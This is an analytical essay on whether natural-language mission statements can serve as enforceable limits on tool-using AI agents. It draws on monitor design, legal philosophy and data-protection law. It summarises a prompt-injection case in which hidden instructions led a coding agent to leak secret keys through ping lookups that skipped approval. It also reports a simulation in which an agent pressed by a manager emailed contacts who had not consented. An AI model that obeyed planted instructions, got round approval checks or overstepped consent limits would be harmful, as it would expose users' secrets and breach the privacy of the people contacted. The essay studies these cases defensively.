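# Natural-language mission statements as enforceable constraints on AI agents

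## What it would take for a mission statement to constrain an agent

A mission statement for an AI agent is a short declaration, in ordinary language, of what the agent is for. An agent here is a system built on a language model that can act through tools such as email, databases and payments, rather than only produce text. A shop might tell its agent to "help our customers resolve problems with their orders". People use mission statements because they are quick to write and because nobody can list in advance everything a useful agent will need to do. Many also want the statement to work as a limit, so that something blocks, or at least detects, actions outside the agent's purpose.

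Some technical designs already use a mission statement to constrain an agent. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), an Internet-Draft on how agents get access to online services, defines a mission as a natural-language description of what the agent intends to accomplish. The agent proposes the mission, and a "person server" acting for the user approves it and then evaluates every later request against it. The sample mission is a trip to Japan for two adults, with a budget of "around $5k" and an itinerary to propose before booking. A program can compare a hotel bill with a number, but it is less clear how it should handle the word "around".

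### Agents, tool calls and monitors

A language model cannot move money or send anything by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, the developer gives the model a list of operations, called tools, and the form their inputs must take. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request, or tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's code then carries out the operation and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no more requests. A tool call for a refund, for example, is only data containing an order number and an amount, and no money moves until the shop's software acts on it.

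Someone can intervene during that interval, but not always the developer. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer usually receives the result after the tool has run.

A monitor is a program or model outside the agent that observes its actions and can block or flag them. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor suspends a tool call, works out the state the system would be in after the call, and checks that state against a policy. If the state breaks the policy, the monitor blocks the call and returns feedback so the agent can try another way. Otherwise, the tool runs.

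The design comes from operating-system security, where it goes back to the 1970s. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, carries over two of its conditions: the designer should treat the model as untrusted, and every security-relevant action must pass through the monitor. On this view, if the monitor blocks a forbidden action before execution, no violation has occurred, whatever the model was attempting. Products of this kind are already on sale. *guardscope* (2026) lists several from Microsoft, including a toolkit that makes a deterministic policy decision on every tool call. Monitors can therefore already stop a tool call, but when the only policy is a mission statement, they have no test for deciding which calls to stop.

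### Purposes, instructions, permissions and prohibitions

An instruction requests a specific, immediate action, such as "refund order 4471". A permission allows the agent to do something, such as issue refunds of up to £200, and a prohibition forbids something, such as emailing customers who have opted out of marketing. A mission statement sets a goal and leaves the agent to choose how to achieve it. A reader has to work out its scope, which is the set of actions it authorises.

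*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, separates what an agent can invoke from what it has authority to do, and points out that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack that shows this difference in practice. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many shell commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which checks whether a remote machine responds. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup that ping triggers. The agent was allowed to run ping, but nobody had authorised it to use the command to send out keys.

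*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a security property, faithfulness to purpose. Under this property, a tool call must be permitted and must also, in its context, serve the agent's mission, so an authorised call can still be a violation. The paper draws the mission from three trusted sources, in ranked order: the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. The user's request is not among them. If a customer asks the shop's agent to write and email a job application, the task lies outside the agent's mission, even though the agent has an instruction and a working email tool.

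Other designs check the agent's actions against the user's request instead. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), an agent can use an otherwise permitted tool only if the user's current request justifies the tool's effect. This would stop a refund nobody had asked for, but the job application is harder to handle because the customer did ask for it.

### Blocking, detecting and sanctioning

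Enforcing a rule can mean blocking violations before they happen, detecting them afterwards, or sanctioning whoever is responsible. People who disagree about whether mission statements are enforceable often have different meanings in mind.

Hardt provides for all three. Before an action that no outside service controls, such as writing a file, the agent can ask the person server for permission, and it must not proceed if refused. After acting, it can file a record, which the server may use to spot anomalies. The user or an administrator can permanently end the mission by revoking it, and the July 2026 version of the draft makes the person or organisation behind the agent accountable for what the agent does. However, the permission step can block an action only if the agent asks. A mission can also list tools that the agent may use without asking, but nothing in the protocol enforces that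 list.

The available evidence differs too. A monitor that blocks tool calls has only the proposed call and whatever came before it. A reviewer has the whole run. Copty and colleagues' after-the-fact detector, for example, receives the ordered tool calls, their outputs and the final answer. A regulator can also demand documents and explanations, and may put the burden of proof on the firm.

An experiment in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) shows how far the three can diverge. It simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contact records and gave an agent the job of emailing quarterly updates. A simulated manager then sent six messages pressing for more recipients. In one condition, the agent's configuration stated that only existing clients who were classed as professional investors and had consented to direct marketing were eligible. In the other, it stated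 only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting", which is effectively a mission statement.

With the constraints written down, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. With the vague sentence, it did so in 13 of 15, and in the worst run it reached 220 people when only 14 were eligible. (The abstract's figure of 2 in 15 for the first condition comes from runs with three messages, so 4 is the fair comparison.) The difference is large, though the evidence comes mostly from one model on one task. In every run of both conditions, the agent made at least one database search that dropped a constraint, so a reviewer who read the searches would have had grounds for concern even in runs where the agent contacted no ineligible people.

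The firm's legal position was the same throughout. Using personal data for direct marketing without consent is an offence in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years' imprisonment, whether or not anyone told the agent so. But the law punishes the missing consent, not the departure from a stated purpose.

### The order-support agent

Suppose the shop's agent has the mission "help our customers resolve problems with their orders". It can read orders and customer records, issue refunds and send email. Its tools allow all five of the following actions.

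| Action | What reaches the monitor | First impression |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunding a broken chair | A refund call with order number and amount | Inside the mission |
| 2. Emailing the customer an advertisement | An email call with recipient and text | Outside it |
| 3. Reading old complaints before deciding on a refund | A record lookup | Unclear |
| 4. Giving the courier the customer's phone number | An email call to the courier | Unclear |
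| 5. Refunding more to a customer whose record shows they are a journalist | A refund call with order number and amount | Improper, but the call looks like action 1 |

The chair and the advertisement are the easy cases, although a marketing department might argue that a discount on a new chair helps a customer whose old one broke.

Looking up old complaints might show the agent that the same chair leg has failed twice before, which bears on the refund. The same lookup might also lead the agent to treat someone as a nuisance for complaining a lot.

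A courier may need the customer's phone number to collect the chair, and collecting the chair is part of putting the order right. But the customer gave the number to the shop, and the mission contains nothing about sharing information. Zhou and Zhang observe that access to a document doesn't necessarily include authority to pass it on.

Most people will think the journalist's refund is improper, but the mission's wording does not rule it out, because a generous refund does help that customer. The reason for the extra money seems wrong, and it becomes apparent only when the refund is compared with the smaller one someone else received for the same chair.

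### The argument against enforceability

The case that no such sentence can bind an agent has five premises.

- P1. Enforcement needs a procedure that tells violation from compliance using what it can observe.
- P2. A mission statement leaves some actions undecided.
- P3. Whether an action serves a purpose depends on reasons that the action does not show.
- P4. Translation into code changes the meaning of the statement.
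- P5. Language models acting as judges err, and they disagree with one another.
- Conclusion. Nobody can enforce a mission statement as written.

The argument applies only to enforcing the mission statement "as written". Under this argument, the shop could still enforce a £200 limit on refunds, as long as nobody mistakes the limit for the mission. The argument also includes only two ways of applying the sentence, code and model judges, and leaves out a human who reads each case.

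P1 depends on how good the procedure has to be. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, sets a strict standard for a gate, a monitor that decides before an irreversible action. A gate is sound if no sequence of proposals ever gets a violation past it, and transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a sequence that complies. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything is sound. A gate enforcing a daily cap on payments to one recipient can be both sound and transparent, because it only needs to add up amounts. Ray contrasts this with a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, where only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal information. If enforcement requires full soundness and transparency, few rules about meaning will satisfy P1. A shop that can tolerate some wrong decisions can use a much less reliable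 procedure.

P2 holds only if the sentence leaves some actions undecided even for a reader who knows all the facts. One source of such actions is open texture, the possibility that, however carefully someone defines a term, a case they did not foresee will arise. The courier's phone number may be such a case. The number of these cases matters because a sentence that leaves the phone number undecided may still rule out the advertisement.

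The gaps in the mission statement must also stay unfilled. Under Hardt's protocol, an agent whose work no longer fits the approved description files an update, and the mission then means the original text plus the updates that the server has accepted. Hardt proposes missions for decisions that nobody can reduce to machine-evaluable rules, and a human or an AI makes those decisions. Whether a sentence with its gaps filled in this way is still the sentence "as written" is debatable.

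*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives a precise version of P3, in which an agent respects a purpose if what it discloses depends only on the context that the purpose authorises it to use. The evidence of a breach is a pair of runs that match in everything the agent may take into account but differ in their outputs. Each run can look compliant on its own, so no guard that checks actions one at a time and never raises a false alarm can catch this kind of breach. The paper deals with disclosures of information, but the journalist's refund has the same structure. Copty and colleagues define a violation within a single run, as any step that is inconsistent with the agent's profile in its context, which fits the journalist's case badly.

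Even so, P3 holds only if the agent's reasons leave no usable trace outside the tool call either. A reviewer might find one by checking which records the agent read, or by running the case again with the customer's occupation changed. P3 also assumes that whether an action serves a purpose depends on the agent's reasons. Someone could hold instead that an action serves a purpose if it tends to bring that purpose about, whatever led the agent to it.

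P4 has two parts. First, someone must turn the sentence into a formal policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes verifying that such a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem. Second, the system must preserve the policy's restrictions at every step down to the tool. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system issues a credential that permits sending any mail, so the mail service will deliver to Bob even though it checks the credential correctly.

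For the premise to hold, such losses must be unavoidable, and they must matter. A translation that forbids too much also changes the meaning, but it blocks some of the shop's useful work and lets nothing improper through. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) calls workflows in ordinary language "easy to write but hard to enforce" and responds by compiling them into explicit states and constraints. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is stricter and does not infer authority from free text at all. Software may draft a structured contract from the user's words, but the user or a trusted service must approve it before anything enforces it. The monitor can then decide whether an action complies with the contract. A defender of P4 will reply that the monitor is now enforcing the contract instead of the original sentence.

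P5 concerns model judges, which are language models asked whether an action complies with a written rule. There is little doubt that they sometimes err, and Copty and colleagues expressly do not assume that anyone can determine consistency with a purpose perfectly. The argument holds only if the judges err too often for the job. Ray shows that, for a single decision on fixed information, there is a limit to how well a monitor can trade off false positives (blocking a permitted action) against false negatives (allowing a forbidden one). No ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can beat that limit. Whether the best attainable trade-off is good enough depends on how much harm the errors do. A wrongly refused refund means an apology and a second attempt, but nobody can take back a phone number once the wrong person has it. Disagreement among model judges should also be compared with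 disagreement among people, since two members of the shop's staff, given the same sentence and the courier's request, might not agree either.

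## Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

Premise P2 is that a mission statement leaves some actions undecided. This can happen because a sentence has two meanings, has unclear borderline cases, applies very broadly, or has a gap that nobody has noticed yet. More careful drafting fixes some of these faults but not all.

An expression is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. "Resolve" can mean fixing a problem, but help desks also use it to mean closing a ticket. If a customer asks for a refund for a broken chair, and the agent refuses and closes the ticket, it has resolved the problem only in the second sense. The shop can remove an ambiguity by writing down which meaning it intends.

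A vague expression has borderline cases. The word "problem" is vague because a chair's missing leg is clearly a problem, but a faint scratch on the underside may or may not be. "Customer" is vague about time. Someone who bought a lamp last week clearly counts, but someone who bought one in 2009 might not. The shop could count anyone who has bought something in the past two years, but that cutoff would be arbitrary.

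Generality is different from vagueness, though the two are easy to confuse. A general term covers many kinds of case, and it may apply without any doubt. "Problem" covers late parcels, double charges and chairs in the wrong colour, and "help" covers explanations, replacements and refunds. The agent therefore has to choose between actions that all fit the words, such as an ordinary refund and the journalist's larger one (action 5).

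Open texture is harder to illustrate because the example must be a case the shop did not foresee. In most sales one person chooses the chair, pays for it and receives it, and shops have usual ways of handling familiar exceptions such as gifts. Suppose that five flatmates pay into an account from which a piece of software buys furniture on its own initiative, and a chair arrives broken. None of the five chose it, and none paid for it alone. The shop may know every fact about the sale and still be unable to say who its customer is.

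The shop left the courier's request for a phone number (action 4) out of the mission. This is an ordinary omission rather than open texture, because any shopkeeper could have foreseen the request, although the two can look alike at first.

### Waismann's argument

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann set out the idea of open texture in 1945. His German term was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The philosopher William Kneale suggested the English name, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann was attacking a crude form of verificationism, the doctrine that a statement's meaning lies in how one would verify it.

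Waismann's first example is the statement that there is a cat next door. Someone goes to look, strokes the animal and makes it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Further inspection will not settle whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because the way people have used the word "cat" does not determine whether it applies to such an animal. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the term applies.

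Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness by whether more precise rules can remove it. People can make a vague word precise because they know which cases are unclear. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. No such agreement can remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from. Even if chemists defined "gold" by its spectrum, they might one day find a substance that passed every test for gold but also gave off an unknown radiation.

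Many philosophers would reject the gold example. On a view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the stuff people call gold, so science can settle the strange case. That reply doesn't help the shop much, because no science settles who counts as a customer.

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. A shop's agent needs to treat the two differently. If it cannot tell whether a caller bought the chair, it lacks a fact that an order number will supply. P2 concerns only the cases that remain open once the facts are known.

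Those cases are also easier to deal with than Waismann's examples might suggest. "Mother" caused no such trouble until medicine allowed one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the pregnancy. Speakers then coined terms such as "gestational mother". Shapiro and Roberts list this as one of several repairs. A community can also decide the new case, or let the word take on two senses. The shop could coin terms for the flatmates too, writing "account holder" and "recipient" instead of "customer". The new words will still have some open texture. Waismann's argument therefore shows that no mission statement decides every possible case in advance, but it gives no reason to expect many undecided cases, or to expect any of them to stay undecided for long.

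### Hart's park and Fuller's truck

Legal philosophers have argued over the same problem with rules that courts do enforce. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes a car, but it is unclear whether it excludes a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. In the penumbra, nobody can deduce the answer from the rule, so someone has to decide whether the word covers the case and take responsibility for the consequences.

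Hart later borrowed the term "open texture" for this fringe of doubt and applied it more loosely than Waismann had. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against stretching Hart's idea to cover the stricter questions that concerned Waismann. Hart's broader usage is more relevant to enforcement, because borderline cases like a toy car in a park that bans vehicles are much more likely to arise than bizarre ones like a cat that comes back to life.

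The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart had misunderstood the easy cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked how Hart would apply the ban on vehicles in the park to a group of patriots who wanted to mount a working Second World War truck there on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, yet it doesn't seem like something the rule should exclude. Fuller argued that readers exclude the ordinary car because they already have a rough idea of the rule's aim, which may be quiet or the safety of people out walking, and a noisy car would defeat either.

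In a second example, police arrest two men under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One is a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but has not yet fallen asleep. Although only the passenger slept, Fuller suggested that a judge might fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law.

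Hart and Fuller were partly responding to different things. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, notes that Hart was arguing against legal realism, a school that stressed how little rules determine court decisions, and that his remarks about clear cases were almost offhand. Fuller took those remarks as a theory that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core of a rule.

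Fuller's account makes a mission statement look promising. If people read every rule in light of its purpose, stating that purpose in the rule saves them from having to infer it.

### When the purpose is the whole rule

People usually interpret an unclear rule by asking what it is for, but this is difficult when the rule already states its purpose, as a mission does. A park keeper who is unsure whether a ban on vehicles covers roller skates can ask what the ban is for. If the shop's agent is unsure whether its mission of helping customers resolve problems with their orders covers sending the courier a phone number, asking what the mission is for seems to lead straight back to the mission.

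Hart later argued, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are therefore partly indeterminate too. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful has decided that peace matters more than the convenience of motorists, but it may never have considered a child in an electric toy car. Until someone weighs the child's pleasure against the quiet, there is no settled purpose for that case for an interpreter to find. The shop may be in the same position with the courier. It wants the chair collected quickly and customers' details kept private, but it has never had to rank the two.

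A mission statement can still give its reader more than a purpose to consult. The shop's sentence also identifies whom the agent should help and with what. The advertisement (action 2) fails under that wording because it resolves no problem with any order. It might have passed if the shop had written "keep our customers happy".

Purposes also serve further purposes. The shop may want problems resolved to encourage repeat business, comply with consumer law or reduce phone calls. A reader in doubt can appeal to these aims, but they conflict. Encouraging repeat business favours generous refunds, while reducing calls may favour closing tickets quickly.

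Interpreting a rule by too general a purpose can lead to a reading that contradicts the rule. Fuller illustrated this with a law against selling absinthe. A judge reasons that the law exists to promote health, believes that absinthe is healthy, and so interprets the law as an order to sell it. An agent could make the same mistake by reasoning that its mission exists to win loyalty, that discounts win loyalty, and that it should therefore email everyone a discount.

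Fuller's safeguard was what he called structure, meaning how a rule's parts fit together and how the rule relates to other rules. A judge may interpret creatively within those limits but may not go beyond them. Fuller admitted that structure has a penumbra of its own, but it is the best reply to the difficulty. A shop's mission is one of many decisions the shop has made, including the tools it has given the agent, its limit on refunds, its privacy notice and the way its staff handled earlier complaints. If the privacy notice tells customers that couriers receive their contact details, the notice settles how to answer the courier's request, even though the mission alone does not. Hart's account adds that each time someone settles an unforeseen case, the aim becomes more definite, and the decision can guide the next one.

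Privacy notices and past decisions are not the mission statement "as written", as a defender of P2 will object, but relying on context should not disqualify a mission statement. Fuller's examples suggest that readers depend on context even for "vehicle" and "sleep", so that standard would also disqualify the rule about vehicles in the park, which park keepers can enforce against cars.

Hart and Fuller also nearly agreed on how to recognise a clear case when a rule is interpreted by its purpose. For Fuller, a case is clear when it falls within the rule however one might formulate the precise objective. Hart considered a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate", and observed that some rates are so extreme that they would defeat any aim the lawmakers could have had. The refund for the broken chair (action 1) passes this test, since it serves loyalty and legal compliance and probably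 saves a phone call too. Reading old complaints (action 3) serves every aim if it reveals that the same leg keeps failing, but it serves at most the wish for fewer calls if the agent uses it to turn away people who complain a lot.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a provision that leaves this much to judgement, such as "refund a reasonable amount", a standard, as opposed to a rule, such as "refund no more than £200". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. A rule's content is decided before people act, whereas a standard's is decided afterwards, when someone applies it to what they did. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, so a detailed provision can still be a standard.

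The shop's mission is a standard in this sense. The shop did not list the permitted actions, so someone has to decide case by case what the mission permits. *Standard Textualism*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that ordinary language typically produces standards. If so, a shop that writes its instructions in plain English will tend to create standards whether it intends to or not, and the difficulty is not limited to mission statements.

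Rules suit anything an agent does thousands of times in much the same way, because a rule takes effort only once, while a standard takes effort at every use. Rules also produce errors, as when a £200 limit blocks a deserved refund of £210 but allows the journalist an unjustified £190. Hart thought that rules work best where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs the rest, which is why the law can have a rule against killing instead of a standard of "due respect for human life". The shop's nearest equivalent is perhaps sending a customer's card details to a stranger.

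Courts routinely enforce standards such as the reasonable care required by negligence law, even though nobody can list beforehand everything that reasonable care will involve. Drivers have to judge for themselves, and some learn only from a court that they judged badly. A monitored agent has one advantage over the driver, because its tool call waits while the monitor decides what the standard requires. However, the monitor may have only a second or two to decide, whereas a court can take months and hear both sides.

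### How people decide when text and purpose conflict

Hart and Fuller relied on their own intuitions about trucks and sleepers. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) tested similar cases on volunteers. In its first study, 272 people read about a restaurant that had banned dogs to stop them from bothering customers, and each person judged four of eight incidents.

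| What the customer brought | Share who judged that the customer broke the rule |
|---|---|
| A dog in a pig costume | 98% |
| A misbehaving dog | 96% |
| A quiet dog that looks like a toy | 90% |
| A guide dog | 48% |
| A stuffed dog | 44% |
| A robot dog | 27% |
| A cat | 23% |
| A goldfish | 7% |

Nearly all the volunteers agreed about the misbehaving dog and the goldfish, but they split almost evenly over the guide dog. The researchers had told them the rule's purpose, so stating a purpose was not enough to produce agreement.

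The second study separated text from purpose more cleanly. Two hundred people judged incidents under four rules, one of which banned shoes in a house to keep the floor clean. Someone in brand new shoes breaks the text of that rule but not its purpose, and someone with muddy bare feet does the reverse. Text influenced judgments more than purpose did, but neither was decisive. The estimated probability that a participant would find a violation was 0.62 when an incident broke only the text and 0.22 when it broke only the purpose.

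In a later study with 364 people, this preference for text appeared only when the researchers also asked whether the person in the story was morally to blame. With that question, average agreement that the person had broken the rule was 4.58 for breaches of text alone and 3.45 for breaches of purpose alone, on a seven-point scale. Without it, the averages were 3.46 and 3.54, which is no real difference. Struchiner and colleagues recruited largely through social media, and many participants had legal training, so the exact figures may not apply to the general public.

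The broader pattern seems to hold elsewhere. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants in total, including a survey experiment across 15 countries. One scenario involved a law that punishes drivers if a breathalyser detects any alcohol (Georgetown Law, *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?*, 2023). A driver who has used mouthwash violates the law's text but not its purpose, while a driver who has taken ecstasy does the reverse. People relied mainly on the text of the rules, though how strongly varied a good deal between countries. Legal experts relied on the text more than others did.

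Hannikainen and colleagues also tested the explanation that a rule's words give people with different values something to converge on. In a game for two players who could not communicate, players moved further towards the literal meaning when they were rewarded for reaching the same verdict. If this explanation is right, a mission statement is at a disadvantage, because it has fewer definite words to converge on than a ban on dogs. This is an inference, since the participants judged conventional rules, not mission statements.

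Interpreting a rule by its purpose may also leave more room for irrelevant feelings. In experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, Katz, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University, found that sympathy for one side swayed participants less when they were told to follow a law's plain meaning than when they were told to consider the legislature's intention or policy. Staff who review refunds against a purpose might likewise be kinder to customers with a moving story.

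### How much falls outside the core

P2 is true. The shop's sentence leaves the courier's request undecided, and no redrafting would rule out every future case like it. But the argument against enforceability fails, because undecided cases do not prevent enforcement in the decided ones. People who disagree about a guide dog still agree about a misbehaving one. A monitor could likewise allow the refund for the broken chair, block the advertisement and pass the courier's request to a member of staff.

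The seriousness of the problem therefore depends on how much of an agent's activity falls outside the core and how harmful that activity is. *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning* (2023) draws on a theory that the vast majority of legal cases are easy and only a small part need more advanced interpretation. This is somewhat encouraging, but the theory is about legal disputes, not agents' tool calls. The few hard cases can also include the most important ones. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent went wrong on consent to marketing, which the vague description of its job did not mention.

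The share of undecided tool calls also determines whether people can handle them. If the shop's agent makes 10,000 calls a day and 1% are undecided, staff have 100 to review, which one person could manage, but at 20% they have 2,000.

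## How law holds organisations to declared purposes

English law once required every company to declare what it was for, and European data protection law now requires anyone who collects personal data to state what the data is for. In both fields, courts or regulators have had to decide whether an act fell within a purpose written in ordinary words. Company law let organisations declare purposes as broad as they liked, so the declarations restricted very little. Data protection law is meant to prevent this by regulating how broad a purpose can be.

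### Company objects

Victorian law required a company to state its objects in a public founding document, the memorandum of association. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's objects were to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and similar equipment, and to carry on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build it, but the company backed out and Riche sued.

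In *Ashbury v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a contract for building a railway was void because it was outside the company's objects, and that even the shareholders' unanimous consent could not have saved it. The company's objects included the business of "general contractors", but Lord Cairns read that phrase together with "mechanical engineers", because on its own it would have let the company make contracts of any kind.

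Making a contract void is a strong remedy because it works even if nobody stops the directors from signing. It was also hard on outsiders like Riche, who lost a claim because of a clause in another party's document.

Company lawyers responded by drafting wider clauses. *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) concerned a rubber and tobacco company whose memorandum listed about thirty groups of objects and said that none was subordinate to any other. The company had underwritten shares in an oil business, and the House of Lords reluctantly held that it had the power to do so. Lord Wrenbury complained that memoranda of this kind buried a company's real object under a mass of words. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that allowed any business the directors thought the company could advantageously carry on alongside its main ones. Under such a clause, a court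 can check little beyond whether the directors honestly held that opinion.

The Companies Act 2006 removed most of the remaining effect of a company's objects clause on outsiders. A company's objects are now unrestricted unless its articles restrict them, and nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution did not allow it (charities have special rules). But directors who ignore a restriction still breach their duty, and a shareholder who learns in time that they plan to do so can ask a court to forbid it.

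The shop could treat its agent's mission the same way. If the shop expected to be penalised whenever the agent went beyond helping customers resolve problems with their orders, its lawyers might add "and anything else that benefits the business" to the mission, so that almost anything the agent did would comply with it.

### Specified, explicit and legitimate

The main EU data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this rule purpose limitation. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version.

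The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) explains each of these words at length. The Working Party, an advisory body made up of Europe's data protection authorities, was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the GDPR kept the basic rule in almost the same words.

A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough for someone to determine which uses of the data it includes. The Working Party thought that "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. But a short purpose can still be specific. The Working Party accepted that most of a bank's clients will understand the basic scope of "providing the financial services requested". A small shop that posts a paper catalogue to 200 customers can also describe its purpose briefly. A large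 online retailer that uses complex analytics to personalise its offers must give much more detail, including the criteria it uses to profile customers.

By this standard, "to resolve problems with your order" would probably be specific enough for the shop's complaint records, but "to help our customers" probably would not. The legal test therefore accepts some sentences about as short and general as a mission statement, even though they leave some cases undecided.

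The organisation must also make the purpose explicit by expressing it clearly, no later than when it collects the data. The Working Party wanted staff, contractors, regulators and the people concerned to understand the purpose in the same way. The disagreement over the guide dog in Struchiner and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is hard to achieve.

"Legitimate" means in accordance with the law in the broadest sense, including employment, consumer and discrimination law. The opinion describes a business that charges white customers more than Asian ones by sending different discounts to people with Asian surnames. A notice that the business may use loyalty-card data for marketing does not make this legitimate.

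An organisation may also declare one purpose and pursue another. The Working Party treated the published purpose as the main indicator of what the processing is for, but not as conclusive. If a notice is misleading or inconsistent, regulators should reconstruct the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect. Failing to state a purpose doesn't free an organisation to use the data as it likes.

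The same approach would apply to an agent's mission. Suppose the shop instructs its agent to resolve problems but judges it by how many new chairs it sells to people who complain. A regulator asking why the shop processes complaints would have good reason to look at the sales targets as well as the mission.

### Deciding whether a new use is compatible

An organisation may use data for a new purpose if it is not incompatible with the original one. The Working Party considered two ways to decide this. A formal assessment would check whether the wording of the original purpose covers the new use. A substantive assessment would also consider the context and how people understand the purpose. The Working Party preferred the substantive assessment, partly because a formal one would encourage organisations to draft purposes more and more legalistically to leave room for further uses. Company lawyers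 had responded to *Ashbury* in much the same way.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR gives a non-exhaustive list of five factors for assessing whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the original purpose. An organisation does not need this assessment if the person has consented to the new use or if certain kinds of legislation authorise it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps similar factors but adds a list of purposes, such as detecting crime, that automatically count as compatible.

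One factor is the link between the original purpose and the new one. The opinion's example is a company that installs a camera at its entrance for security and then uses the recordings to show that its receptionist is often away from her desk. Checking an employee's performance is unrelated to security, which strongly suggests that the new use is incompatible.

Another factor is the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the person. The test is stricter when people had little choice about providing the data. In one example, bus drivers must take a breath test before each shift, and their employer secretly uses the recorded times to check whether they arrived late.

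The nature of the data matters too, because information about health, religion or criminal convictions needs more protection. The opinion's example is a doctor who gives his wife the details of recently discharged patients so that her travel agency can offer them recuperative holidays.

Assessors must also consider the possible consequences for the person, which can be serious even when the data seems harmless. In another of the opinion's examples, a department store uses shopping habits to work out which customers are pregnant. A father discovers his teenage daughter's pregnancy after the store sends advertisements to the family home.

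The last factor is whether the organisation has appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes. Clear information and a real choice also count as safeguards. The opinion contrasts the department store with a gardening chain that asks customers whether they want personalised discounts and explains how it calculates them. The chain also profiles its customers, but the Working Party considered this much less problematic.

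These factors can be applied to two of the shop agent's actions.

| Factor | Action 2: emailing an advertisement | Action 4: giving the courier a phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Weak, because the advertisement does nothing for the order | Close, if the courier needs the number to collect the chair |
| Context | Customers may expect some offers from a shop, but not in reply to a complaint | Customers often expect a courier to phone about a collection |
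| Nature of the data | An email address and perhaps a purchase history | A phone number |
| Consequences | Usually mild annoyance | A useful call, though the courier could misuse the number |
| Safeguards | A chance to refuse marketing | A contract limiting the courier to this collection, or a temporary number |

The factors do not clearly settle whether the advertisement is a compatible use. The Working Party discussed a similar case, in which a retailer that delivers boxes of organic vegetables wants to send its customers offers on products such as organic dairy. It considered this use neither obviously compatible nor obviously incompatible.

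The EU's ePrivacy Directive and the corresponding UK regulations set more specific rules for marketing emails. A shop can email existing customers about its own similar products if it offered them an opt-out when it collected their addresses and offers one in every message. The shop's software could check some of these conditions without interpreting a purpose. However, an advertisement that meets all of them may be lawful but still fall outside the agent's mission.

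Giving the courier the phone number is probably compatible with the original purpose of handling the order, and may simply be part of it. In one of the opinion's examples, a vehicle registry gives a car manufacturer the contact details of owners whose cars have a dangerous fault, under a contract that forbids using them for marketing. The Working Party thought this was likely to be compatible. In another example, a school gives families' contact details to a charity that runs a workshop on internet safety. The workshop suits the school's aims, but the school could have told the families about it directly, which suggests that the transfer is incompatible.

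In the courier example, much depends on whether the shop could arrange the collection without sharing the number. If the customer has already chosen a time on the shop's website, the courier may not need to call. The factors help the decision-maker focus on facts that are easier to establish than the mission's scope, though they don't produce a score.

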